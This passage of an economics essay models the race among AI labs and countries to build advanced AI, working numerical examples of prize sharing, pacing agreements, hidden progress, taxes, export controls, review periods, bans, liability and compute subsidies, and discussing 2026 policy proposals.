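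| 30% | 4.6 | 18.9 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| 44% | 6.3 | 23.2 |

A share of 20% delays entry by only nine months but recovers more than half of the lost profit. The ideal share depends only on the discount rate and the rate of cost decline. It is 39% if costs halve every two years and 47% at Epoch AI's central rate.

The contract has to divide income rather than profit, unless it splits profit exactly equally. If the loser received 40% of what remained after costs, the winner would get more than the loser as soon as there was any profit. The labs would therefore still race to invest at 3.3 years, when there is no profit to divide.

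Tan also proposes prize sharing, through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the gains from AGI after somebody has built it. Tan's share has a different purpose, which is to stop anybody from deploying while the two players together expect to lose. If I is the cost of the project and X is each player's expected loss from a catastrophe, Tan's formula is

s = X / (I + 2X).

When X is $40bn, the two labs together stop losing after 5.6 years, when the project's cost has fallen to $20bn. The formula gives a share of 40 / (20 + 80), or 40%, which does delay entry until then. With no danger, the formula gives zero, because it leaves out the money labs save by waiting for a lower price.

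Tan recommends a share higher than the formula gives, because a delay does limited harm, while the harm from a catastrophe may have no limit. In the invented race without danger, a share above about 47% would make each lab want the other to pay for the project, and both might wait too long. If X is $120bn, so that building is never worthwhile for the two labs together, any fixed share below half only postpones the race, because the project's cost keeps falling toward zero.

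The agreement's weak point is enforcement, because the winner has to pay $43.7bn when it needs its rival least. If winning brings the overwhelming power that Tan describes, no court could make the winner pay.

Tan thinks inspections would help early on, because a lab risks little by waiting while inspectors confirm that its rival is far from finished. Near the end, a lagging lab would learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants inspections to be combined with prize sharing.

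### Punishing a rival over many rounds

Punishment becomes possible if development takes many rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries in this position. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. AGI then arrives with a fixed probability q. If it arrives, the game ends. Otherwise, both countries collect some income from ordinary AI progress and play again.

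Suppose the first of two countries to reach AGI gets $100bn and the second gets nothing. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth $25bn. But if AGI arrives while either country is accelerating, each country pays a cost c. If c is $10bn and the countries choose only once, each should accelerate whatever the other does. If c is above $25bn, they are in a stag hunt, where each should wait if the other waits and accelerate if the other accelerates.

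In the repeated game, the countries can agree to keep to the baseline and to accelerate forever if either breaks the agreement. Let M be each country's income per round when both hold back, N its income when both accelerate, F its income when it accelerates alone, and a the $25bn advantage. The agreement holds if

c + (M − N)(1 − q)/q > qa + (F − N)(1 − q).

The left side is the value of lasting cooperation, and the right side is a country's gain from one round of cheating. Suppose M is $3bn, N is $2bn and F is $4bn, and a country that holds back alone earns $1bn. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is $19bn and the right side is $4.3bn, so the agreement holds. At 50%, the left side is $11bn and the right side is $13.5bn, so it fails. The agreement fails above about 41% because the game is then too likely to end before the victim can respond.

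Abraham and colleagues keep q constant but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement that was stable for years could fail as AGI gets close, which is also when Tan expects a rush.

The example also assumes that moving slowly brings in more ordinary income than racing. This could be true if racing mainly wastes money. But if customers pay much more for newer models, N could exceed M, and the threat to accelerate would be a much weaker deterrent. The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating.

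### Paying the follower in discoveries

A leader might instead pay its follower to stop competing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why this would not work. A follower that received one large payment could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in installments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal.

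One proposed solution is for the leader to share knowledge with the follower in exchange for the follower giving up research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. The deal also reduces accidents, because only the leader tries out new technology and the follower receives what the leader has already tested.

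The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They acknowledge that other things, such as alliances, helped keep that number low.

Whether both sides accept a deal may depend on how far the follower is behind. In one example, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer fears being overtaken. Raising the stakes of the final breakthrough can make a deal easier to reach, since a leader with more to lose will pay to remove even a distant rival.

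By this reasoning, leading American labs may be too close together for such a deal, since they are only months apart. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that these labs rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A gap of that size might be more suitable, but a follower that already learns much from published models and distillation has less reason to give up research in exchange for old discoveries.

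### Matching the speed of safety work

In the models above, the parties agree to wait or move slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms would advance only as fast as safety work allows. Each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time.

Safety work advances at a fixed fraction v of the firms' maximum speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety work has reached. If the firms pause above that level, the existing system remains dangerous until safety work catches up.

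A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. When firms race, both always go at full speed. When they pace, the leader normally lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety work. The hazard rate above the safe level determines which pattern can last:

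- Below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible.
- Between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 12%, safety work moves at half the maximum speed and the discount rate is 10%. Profits then grow at 8% a year if both firms race and 4% if both pace. The extra 4 percentage points from racing are worth the danger only if the hazard is below 4% a year, which is the lower limit.

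The upper limit is the hazard above which a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. A leader that drops to the safe speed gives up 10% a year of growth from its own technology and escapes the danger until the follower catches up, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 10%. Between 4% and 10%, both firms gain if they slow down together, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and is safe only briefly.

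In that middle range, the threat to race forever after any cheating is enough to keep both firms pacing, because a firm that cheats doesn't win everything at once and still has future profits to lose.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the hazard is 7%, two equally advanced firms that are already above the safe level will pause only if safety work can catch up within about 4.3 years. Lifland argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, firms that would have paced themselves from a safe starting point may prefer to keep racing once they are above the safe level.

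Fudenberg and Koh show that firms in the middle range can sometimes earn more by agreeing to take turns developing beyond the safe level than by pacing. The agreement best for the firms may therefore be more dangerous than the one the public would choose.

### Hidden progress

AI labs use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival can't see the capability before deployment. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. If firms advance at half speed while doing safety work and the delay is two years, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to a year of full-speed work, and keeps it even if its rival then races.

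The table uses the same figures as before. Pacing is worth 16.7 years of current profits at every hazard rate, because pacing firms are never in danger.

| Hazard rate above the safe level | Value of racing (years of current profits) | What can last if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.0 | Racing | None |
| 4.2% | 16.1 | Racing or pacing | 7 months |
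| 5% | 14.3 | Racing or pacing | 2.8 years |
| 7% | 11.1 | Racing or pacing | 9.6 years |
| 12% | 7.1 | Pacing | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 4.2%, eight months of secrecy would make pacing impossible, while at 7% the firms could tolerate years of it. For the last column, Fudenberg and Koh use the ordinary Nash equilibrium, a weaker test under which racing remains possible at every hazard rate. Transparency therefore allows firms to pace themselves but doesn't guarantee that they will.

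They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. This would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw.

### What a common rule could achieve

Gan models labs that can't punish each other, because each commits a fixed share of its computing power to research. A promise to slow down would not hold in this model, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore compares racing with a rule that binds every lab.

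The best rule for the three labs together would cut research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%. They would still finish, after 69 months instead of 18, because by then they would have almost 3,000 times as much computing power. If each lab spent 5% of its computing power on safety, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%. If each spent 25%, the risk would fall from 53.6% to 4.1%.

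This gap arises because labs compete to be first and because each ignores part of the harm its research may do. The share due to competition depends on which cause Gan removes first. If arriving first brought no advantage, labs would put 0.33% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 12%, which would close 91% of the gap. If labs still competed but each counted all the harm its own research may do, research would fall to 3.1% and the risk to 33%, leaving 39% of the gap due to competition. Gan's overall figure of 65% is the average of these two shares. The causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the harm acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

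One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. With a smaller prize, rivals could even respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan also leaves out any danger after the labs reach the final level of ability.

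The number of months is also sensitive to other assumptions. If a lead mattered half as much in the contest, racing labs would take 29 months instead of 18. If full-speed development took 36 months, the common rule would stretch it to 84. A rule that could delay the labs by at most 12 months would leave the risk at 47%, so much of the benefit in Gan's model comes from a very long delay.

Gan reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about how better safety research affects a race. In Gan's model, when safety research is more productive, each month of delay prevents less harm, so labs have less reason to wait and they race faster. This cancels 26–34% of the safety gain in most of the cases Gan calculates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety work lets pacing firms grow almost as quickly as racing ones, so pacing becomes easier to sustain. A lab that can use new safety methods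 to release products sooner is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some results private, which brings back part of the race. Foreign rivals would also learn from whatever the labs published.

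### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter on the pace of AI development, which had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development. Better tools for checking on rivals would make hidden progress easier to detect, but the letter did not commit any company to slow down.

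In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slower pace. Amodei later summarized the plan as three steps: evaluators inside the labs, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements can help when racing and pacing are both possible, because each lab needs a reason to expect the others to slow down. But a lab that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so the statements alone are weak evidence that a lab will do so itself.

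Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence because it required a sacrifice. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Even so, the sacrifice may have been small. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 31.1% if it falls six weeks behind two equal rivals. With a $100bn prize, that is an expected loss of $2.3bn. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, both the sacrifice and the safety gain are much smaller.

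In a winner-take-all race between equal labs, Anthropic would have lost everything by delaying for six weeks. The company evidently doesn't think it is in such a race, or expects its rivals to slow down too. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Investors do not seem to have feared a serious loss, but they were also reacting to proposals for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals.

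Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the voluntary wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

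Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of authoritarian rivals. Much of this disagreement is about what the other side would do. A long pause is a more convincing signal than a statement, but the side that pauses sacrifices more if its rival keeps going.

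On September 29, the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the four layers of safeguards Gan describes, each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and contains nothing about the speed of development.

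Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. If audits pushed all three labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the accord has a better chance of slowing the race, because audits could reveal hidden progress. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, so a lab may learn nothing new about its rivals.

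### Cartels and incumbents

A joint delay can look like a cartel. In the invented race without danger, the labs gain $46.5bn by waiting, while their customers get the technology three years later and nobody becomes safer. A contract that paid 44% of the winner's income to the loser would look even more suspicious, because it would remove most of the reason to compete. An agreement to slow down is easier to defend when the delay reduces a danger to the public, but the same agreement can also raise the labs' profits, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

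American law can permit some cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. Gan distinguishes rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes a law firm's warning that this may raise antitrust concerns.

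Critics also say that pacing would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on what an agreement restricts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing usually helps the follower, because the leader holds back while the follower catches up at full speed. A rule like Gan's, which gives every lab the same research share, would let the leader keep its head start.

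Newcomers are harder to accommodate. If two labs agree to wait until year 6.3 and a third stays out, the third can invest just before then and take the whole prize. The two labs must therefore include every capable rival in the agreement or keep new ones from appearing. Each new member reduces the others' share of the $46.5bn, so the labs would profit more from keeping newcomers out, as the critics fear.

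## Working out what a regulation does to the dates

A government can slow AI development by making it more expensive, or by controlling when labs may build and use new systems. It can also subsidize development, sometimes to try to make it safer. The table shows what several such measures would do in the hypothetical winner-take-all race.

| Measure | First entry (years) | System in use (years) | Labs' combined profit, valued today ($bn) |
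|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Tax that doubles both labs' costs | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Export control that doubles one lab's costs | 4.3 | 4.3 | 32.5 |
| One-year wait between building and use | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ban until year 5 | 5.0, by both labs | 5.0 | 22.7 |
| Subsidy that halves both labs' costs | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Subsidy that halves one lab's costs | 3.3 | 3.3 | 35.9 |

### Taxes and price caps

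A tax that doubles the cost of the project delays entry by one year, because the cost halves every year. The winner then spends $50bn on the project and pays $50bn in tax. The labs are no worse off, since the race would have eliminated their profit anyway, and the government collects $32.5bn in today's money. Taking half of the winner's income would also delay entry by one year.

A tax that multiplied costs by 7.9 would delay entry in the race to 6.3 years, the date a lab with no rival would choose without the tax. It would raise $46.5bn in today's money, equal to all the profit lost to the race. But the same tax would make a lab with no rival wait until 9.3 years, so a government needs to know whether there is a race before it sets the tax. It also needs to know how fast costs are falling. At Epoch AI's central estimate, doubling the cost delays entry by only six months.

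A tax can also depend on how dangerous the system is. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems become better and safer with longer development. In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. If the paper's discount rate of 0.1 means 10% a year, the firms release after 0.38 years, although 2.64 years would be best for society. A tax equal to the expected harm from a release delays it only to 0.78 years, because each firm still wants to be first.

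Setting such a tax is hard in practice. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, cited by Choi and colleagues, find that a tax on expected harm doesn't achieve the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger. They propose regulating experiments and public release as separate stages instead.

Governments have also regulated prices and entry in markets where firms race to adopt new technology. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, finds that such rules often slow adoption, which benefits society, by reducing the incentive to preempt a rival. In the softer-prize example, if a price cap cuts what a lab earns while it is alone in the market from $10bn a year to $7bn, the first lab enters at 6.2 years instead of 5.4. The second lab still enters at 7.6 years, and each lab's project is still worth $16.3bn today, because without the cap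 the first lab would have used up the extra income by entering earlier.

Riordan also finds that regulation can change which firm goes first, so that one firm adopts sooner and the other later. Suppose the price cap applies only to a lab that has a tiny cost advantage and would have led at 5.4 years. Its rival can now lead at 6.2 years instead of following at 7.6, and the capped lab waits until 7.6. Riordan applies the analysis to American cable and telephone companies, which faced different rules as they considered fiber optics.

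### Export controls

Export controls aim to raise only a rival's costs. Like sabotage, controls that double the rival's cost let the favored lab wait a year longer, when it pays $50bn and earns a profit worth $32.5bn today. If controls quadruple the rival's cost, the favored lab can wait until year 5.3 and earn a profit worth $44.0bn today. Once the rival's cost is about eight times as high, the favored lab can wait until its solo date, year 6.3, and stricter controls don't increase its profit further. The first doubling of the rival's cost provides 70% of the possible gain.

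Chip controls raise only part of a lab's costs. If computing makes up 60% of the rival's budget and the controls double the price of computing, the rival's total costs rise by 60%. That gives the favored lab about eight extra months in the invented example, and about four at Epoch AI's central rate.

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to computing that Chinese companies use remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a data center needs a license to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers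 headquartered in the United States.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The effect on a Chinese lab's dates depends on what it would pay for the next best source of computing and how often BIS grants licenses. A lab that can switch to domestic chips at a modest extra cost loses only a few months.

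American labs may not use the extra time to slow down. The controls give the United States a longer lead, but two American labs with equal costs still race each other to enter at 3.3 years, however expensive computing becomes in China. Using that lead to delay would require an agreement or a rule among the American labs, which is why Amodei's plan combines export controls with joint action on the pace of development.

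The record so far suggests that leading labs have used little of any extra time to slow down. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China before the new rule, yet the computation used for frontier models kept growing about fivefold a year. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether American labs would have moved even faster if their Chinese rivals had been better supplied with chips.

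Announcing controls in advance can make a rival invest sooner. Without controls, the fearful lab from the earlier example, which would lose $50bn if the commercial lab won, would invest just before 3.3 years. If it learned that its costs would double at 3 years, it would invest just before then, about four months earlier, even though the project would cost $125bn. BIS filed its rule for public inspection on November 16, three days before it took effect. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", so companies had some warning and may have secured computing capacity beforehand.

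### Waiting before use

A rule might let labs build a system at any time but make them wait a year before using it. In the invented race, the $100bn prize is then worth $90.5bn on the day a lab pays for the project. The winner enters at 3.5 years instead of 3.3 and uses the system at 4.5 years. The rule delays entry by less than two months and use by almost 14. It doesn't change the order in which two equal labs finish, because it applies to both.

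A wait of d years delays entry by rd/g years. A 60-day wait would therefore delay entry by about nine days and use by about 69 days. A 90-day wait would delay entry by about 13 days and use by about 103 days.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would come at a different point, before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one. He has argued that frontier models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and already pose serious risks to cybersecurity. The wait would give the lab time to find such dangers before the model speeds up its research.

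This kind of wait delays a lab more when the new model is more useful. If the model would double the speed of research, a lab that works at the old speed for 60 days does half the work it could have done, so it loses 30 days. If the model would make research ten times faster, the lab loses 54 days. Over the six further generations that Häggström imagines, waits of 60 to 90 days each would delay the lab by six to nine months in the first case and 11 to 16 months in the second. That is much longer than the delay from the voluntary 14-day wait, but still short compared with the years that some researchers think safety work needs.

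A waiting period that applied to only one lab would probably take that lab out of the race. If it built the system and then had to wait a year to use it, its rival could see this, build its own and use it first. The regulated lab would foresee this and never invest. Its rival could then safely wait until 6.3 years to invest, as if it were alone. The technology would arrive three years later than in an open race, but the unregulated lab would be certain to win. A government that fears a foreign lab will therefore hesitate to impose a long wait on its own labs.

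### Would firms release worse systems?

Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period makes things worse. In this version of the model, a firm announces that its system is ready and then can't develop it further during a review of fixed length. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the full length of the review, so they would release less developed systems on the same date as before. In the main example, a review of 0.19 years would cut the quality of the released systems from 32% of the maximum to 17%.

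The algebra gives a different answer. Suppose a firm announces at time a and the review lasts Δ years. If v(a) is the value of the frozen system, the first firm gets

0.7 × v(a) × e^(−r(a + Δ)).

The second firm gets 0.3 times the value of its own system, discounted in the same way from its own announcement date. Both payoffs therefore contain the factor e^(−rΔ), which cancels when a firm compares going first with going second. The review doesn't change this comparison, so the firms still announce after 0.38 years. They release after 0.57 years, and the quality is unchanged.

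Qi divides by this factor in the appendix and recovers the original condition, but then mistakenly subtracts the length of the review from the announcement date anyway. By Qi's own measure, the review would raise social welfare slightly, from −0.59 to −0.58, not lower it to −1.14. In the invented race, the entry date does move a little, because the wait postpones the prize but not the cost.

If firms could keep improving their systems during the review, only the release date would matter to them. A firm would then announce earlier to start the review sooner, and would still release after 0.38 years. Qi expects a later release of a better system in this case, but that would happen only if the regulator refused to start the review until the system met some standard.

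Freezing a system can still cause problems that the model omits, for example if a lab finds a flaw during the review and is not allowed to fix it. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Qi considers it an open empirical question whether these reviews have lowered the quality of Chinese systems.

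### Bans and what happens when they end

A ban changes the dates only if it covers a time when somebody would otherwise have invested. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they could develop shared safety protocols. According to Choi and colleagues, 33,707 people had signed it by September 2024. In the invented race, a six-month ban starting today would not delay entry, because nobody would invest in the first 3.3 years anyway. If the ban started just before the 3.3-year mark, it would delay entry by six months.

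If the ban lasts until year 5, the cost falls to $31.25bn by then, and both labs want to invest as soon as it ends. If neither can see the other's payment in time and each has an even chance of winning, each expects a profit of $18.75bn, so both pay. Together they spend $62.5bn on a prize that one lab could have won for $31.25bn. With three labs, each would still expect a profit of about $2bn, and together they would spend almost the whole value of the prize.

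A tax that multiplied costs by 3.2 would also move the first entry to year 5. Only one lab would pay the tax, and the government would collect $41.7bn in today's money. Under the ban, the two labs keep $22.7bn of that sum and waste the other $19.0bn on the duplicate project. A government could avoid the waste by auctioning a single permit to start in year 5, but it would then be choosing to allow only one builder.

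Labs would have a strong reason to break the ban shortly before it ended. A lab that started just before year 5 would be alone and make $68.75bn, instead of the $18.75bn it could expect by waiting. A penalty would have to cost the lab $50bn to deter it, or $100bn if it had only a 50% chance of being caught.

Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

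Opponents of pauses argue that AI ability would jump suddenly when a ban ends, because chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them for large projects. In the invented example, $100bn buys 3.2 times as much effective computation at 5 years as at 3.3 years. Labs could therefore skip the intermediate systems from which people would have learned about the dangers. Weaker labs could also afford to join in by then, so there might be more competitors.

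However, a jump of this kind mostly catches up with where development would have been without the ban. The system still arrives 1.7 years later than in the open race, which leaves more time for safety work. The jump may also be smaller than it seems, because costs would probably fall more slowly while every lab held back. If the ban halved the rate of decline, the project would still cost $177bn in year 5, and neither lab would invest then. If costs then fell at the old rate again, the first lab would enter at 5.8 years, with no rush on the day the ban ended.

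The size of the jump therefore depends largely on what the ban covers. A ban on large training runs alone would let labs continue small experiments and stockpile chips, so it would allow a larger jump than a ban that also limited research and chip production. A government could also lift the ban in stages, for example by raising the permitted size of training runs every few months. Labs would then have to build the intermediate systems, though they would probably race to reach each new limit.

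### Minimum safety standards

A safety standard may delay a lab by making its project more expensive or by setting a test that it can't yet pass. If the required safety work adds 20% to the cost of the invented project, both labs enter about three months later. If no lab can pass the test before year 5, the standard works like a ban until then, and several labs may invest as soon as they can pass. But unlike a ban, the standard lets a lab invest earlier if it finds a faster way to make its system safe. The labs then compete to pass the test, which is useful only if the test measures the dangers that matter.

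Qi finds that a well-chosen minimum standard achieves the best outcome for society. In the main example, it delays release from 0.38 to 2.64 years. Quality in the model depends only on development time, so the standard is equivalent to a ban on release before 2.64 years. Correcting the error about waiting periods does not overturn Qi's preference for standards within the model, because a standard makes firms spend longer on development, whereas a review of a frozen system only postpones its release. A standard set too high would delay useful systems for too long.

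Qi acknowledges that real standards are harder to set. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to test them against attacks and report serious incidents. It also requires checks on high-risk AI systems before companies sell them, but the bodies writing the technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines. If a company can't find out how to comply, the standard may cause a delay without making anything safer. Companies can also release their systems earlier outside the EU. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have set safety requirements for frontier developers. The law that replaced it in 2025 requires them to disclose information but not to pass tests.

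### Liability

In Tan's model, liability can make the size of a shared catastrophe matter again, because the lab that causes it pays extra. Tan finds that this extra liability should be twice the loss to one lab, since the lab that builds the system puts both labs at risk.

Suppose the invented system still has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cost each lab $200bn, an expected loss of $40bn each. Without liability, the first lab enters at 3.3 years. A liability of $200bn delays entry to 4.1 years. The $400bn set by Tan's rule delays it to 5.6 years, when entry no longer leaves the two labs worse off in total. In the earlier case, where a catastrophe costs each lab $600bn, the rule sets liability at $1,200bn, but $500bn would be enough to stop either lab from building.

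These sums are far more than most companies could pay. If a lab has only $100bn to lose, liability above that amount gives it no more reason to be careful, and its expected cost is at most $20bn. That delays entry by about four months. Tan accepts that no company or government could cover twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that partial liability would still reduce the danger.

Liability for an existential catastrophe also has a more basic limit, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore wants labs to hand over collateral before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A lab would lose the collateral if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan argues that this would also deter existential risks, because the same flaws in an AI system could cause both survivable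 and unsurvivable disasters.

With this trigger, the collateral works more like a fine for breaking a safety standard than like ordinary liability. In Tan's formula, the lab pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the lab is certain to lose the collateral by deploying without a certificate, $80bn deters it as much as a 20% chance of losing $400bn, which makes the scheme much more affordable. But the scheme's value then depends on whether the certifier can recognize a dangerous system.

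Even a fine that is certain to be imposed barely delays a lab when the prize is large enough. An $80bn fine would delay a lab with a prize gap of $1,000bn by only about six weeks. Tan therefore recommends combining liability with a scheme for sharing the prize.

Choi and colleagues recommend making a firm liable for less than the full harm to society. A firm doesn't receive all the benefits of its product, so making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. In their model of a single firm, the right amount depends on how the benefits are divided between the firm and its customers. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the harm. Tan's model gives a higher figure, partly because it includes no benefits to customers.

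Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is not enough when two firms compete, since each may still rush to gain the advantage of being first. They suggest reducing that advantage and encouraging labs to use more varied methods, so that their systems are less likely to share flaws. They think direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified because firms may also rush out of fear of missing out. By May 2026, the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the act until 2027.

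### Subsidized computing

A subsidy that pays half of both labs' costs brings entry forward to 2.3 years. The project then costs $200bn, of which the winner and the government each pay $100bn. The labs still make no profit, so the government has paid only to get the technology a year sooner.

If the subsidy goes to one lab, the first entry stays at 3.3 years, because the favored lab only needs to enter just before its rival would. It pays $50bn and keeps a profit worth $35.9bn today. The lab would choose to enter earlier only if the subsidy covered more than 87% of the cost. A moderate subsidy therefore decides which lab enters first without changing the date, so the case for it depends on whether the favored lab would build a safer system than its rival.

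Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine that question in a model with no entry dates. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of disaster. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In the model, performance is proportional to the computing spent on it raised to the exponent β. Safety is proportional to the computing spent on it raised to the exponent α, divided by performance raised to the exponent θ.

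If a lab multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that each kind of research improves with the square root of computing. Doubling all spending then reduces safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 16% if θ is 1.5, but increases it by 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical labs, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only when θ is greater than α/β. A tax on computing could therefore make AI more dangerous if safety research needs a lot of computing and better systems aren't much harder to control.

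In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The favored lab gets so far ahead that its rivals can't compete, and it can then spend its cheap computing on safety. A moderate subsidy can raise the risk by encouraging the favored lab to put more into performance while its rivals are still close enough to win. Jensen and colleagues warn against using the extreme case to judge moderate policies. The large-subsidy result also assumes that a lab gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. A lab that could sell a better system for more money would have a reason to keep improving performance.

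Subsidizing the more careful lab is better than subsidizing the less careful one when the less careful lab greatly underestimates how hard safety is and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the labs' beliefs about the difficulty of safety are closer together, the subsidy may do more good at the less careful lab. The same can be true when the labs differ instead in how much they expect a disaster to harm them, because a lab that is worried about disaster gives up less safety under competitive pressure. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of assumptions, so they describe them as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

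Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data, and supporting open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Cheap alternatives would reduce the advantage of being first, and a wider range of researchers might develop systems that don't all share the same flaws. But Qi finds that when a slower firm publishes its model openly, the leader may release sooner to earn what it can before the market changes.

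These recommendations differ because the subsidies would affect the race in different ways. Jensen and colleagues' large subsidy makes one lab safe from being overtaken, while Choi and colleagues want to make being overtaken matter less. Helping the second-placed lab catch up, without changing what the winner gets, would do neither. If one lab in the invented race has costs 2.5 times as high as its rival's, the rival can wait until 4.6 years to enter. A subsidy that made their costs equal would bring the first entry back to 3.3 years.

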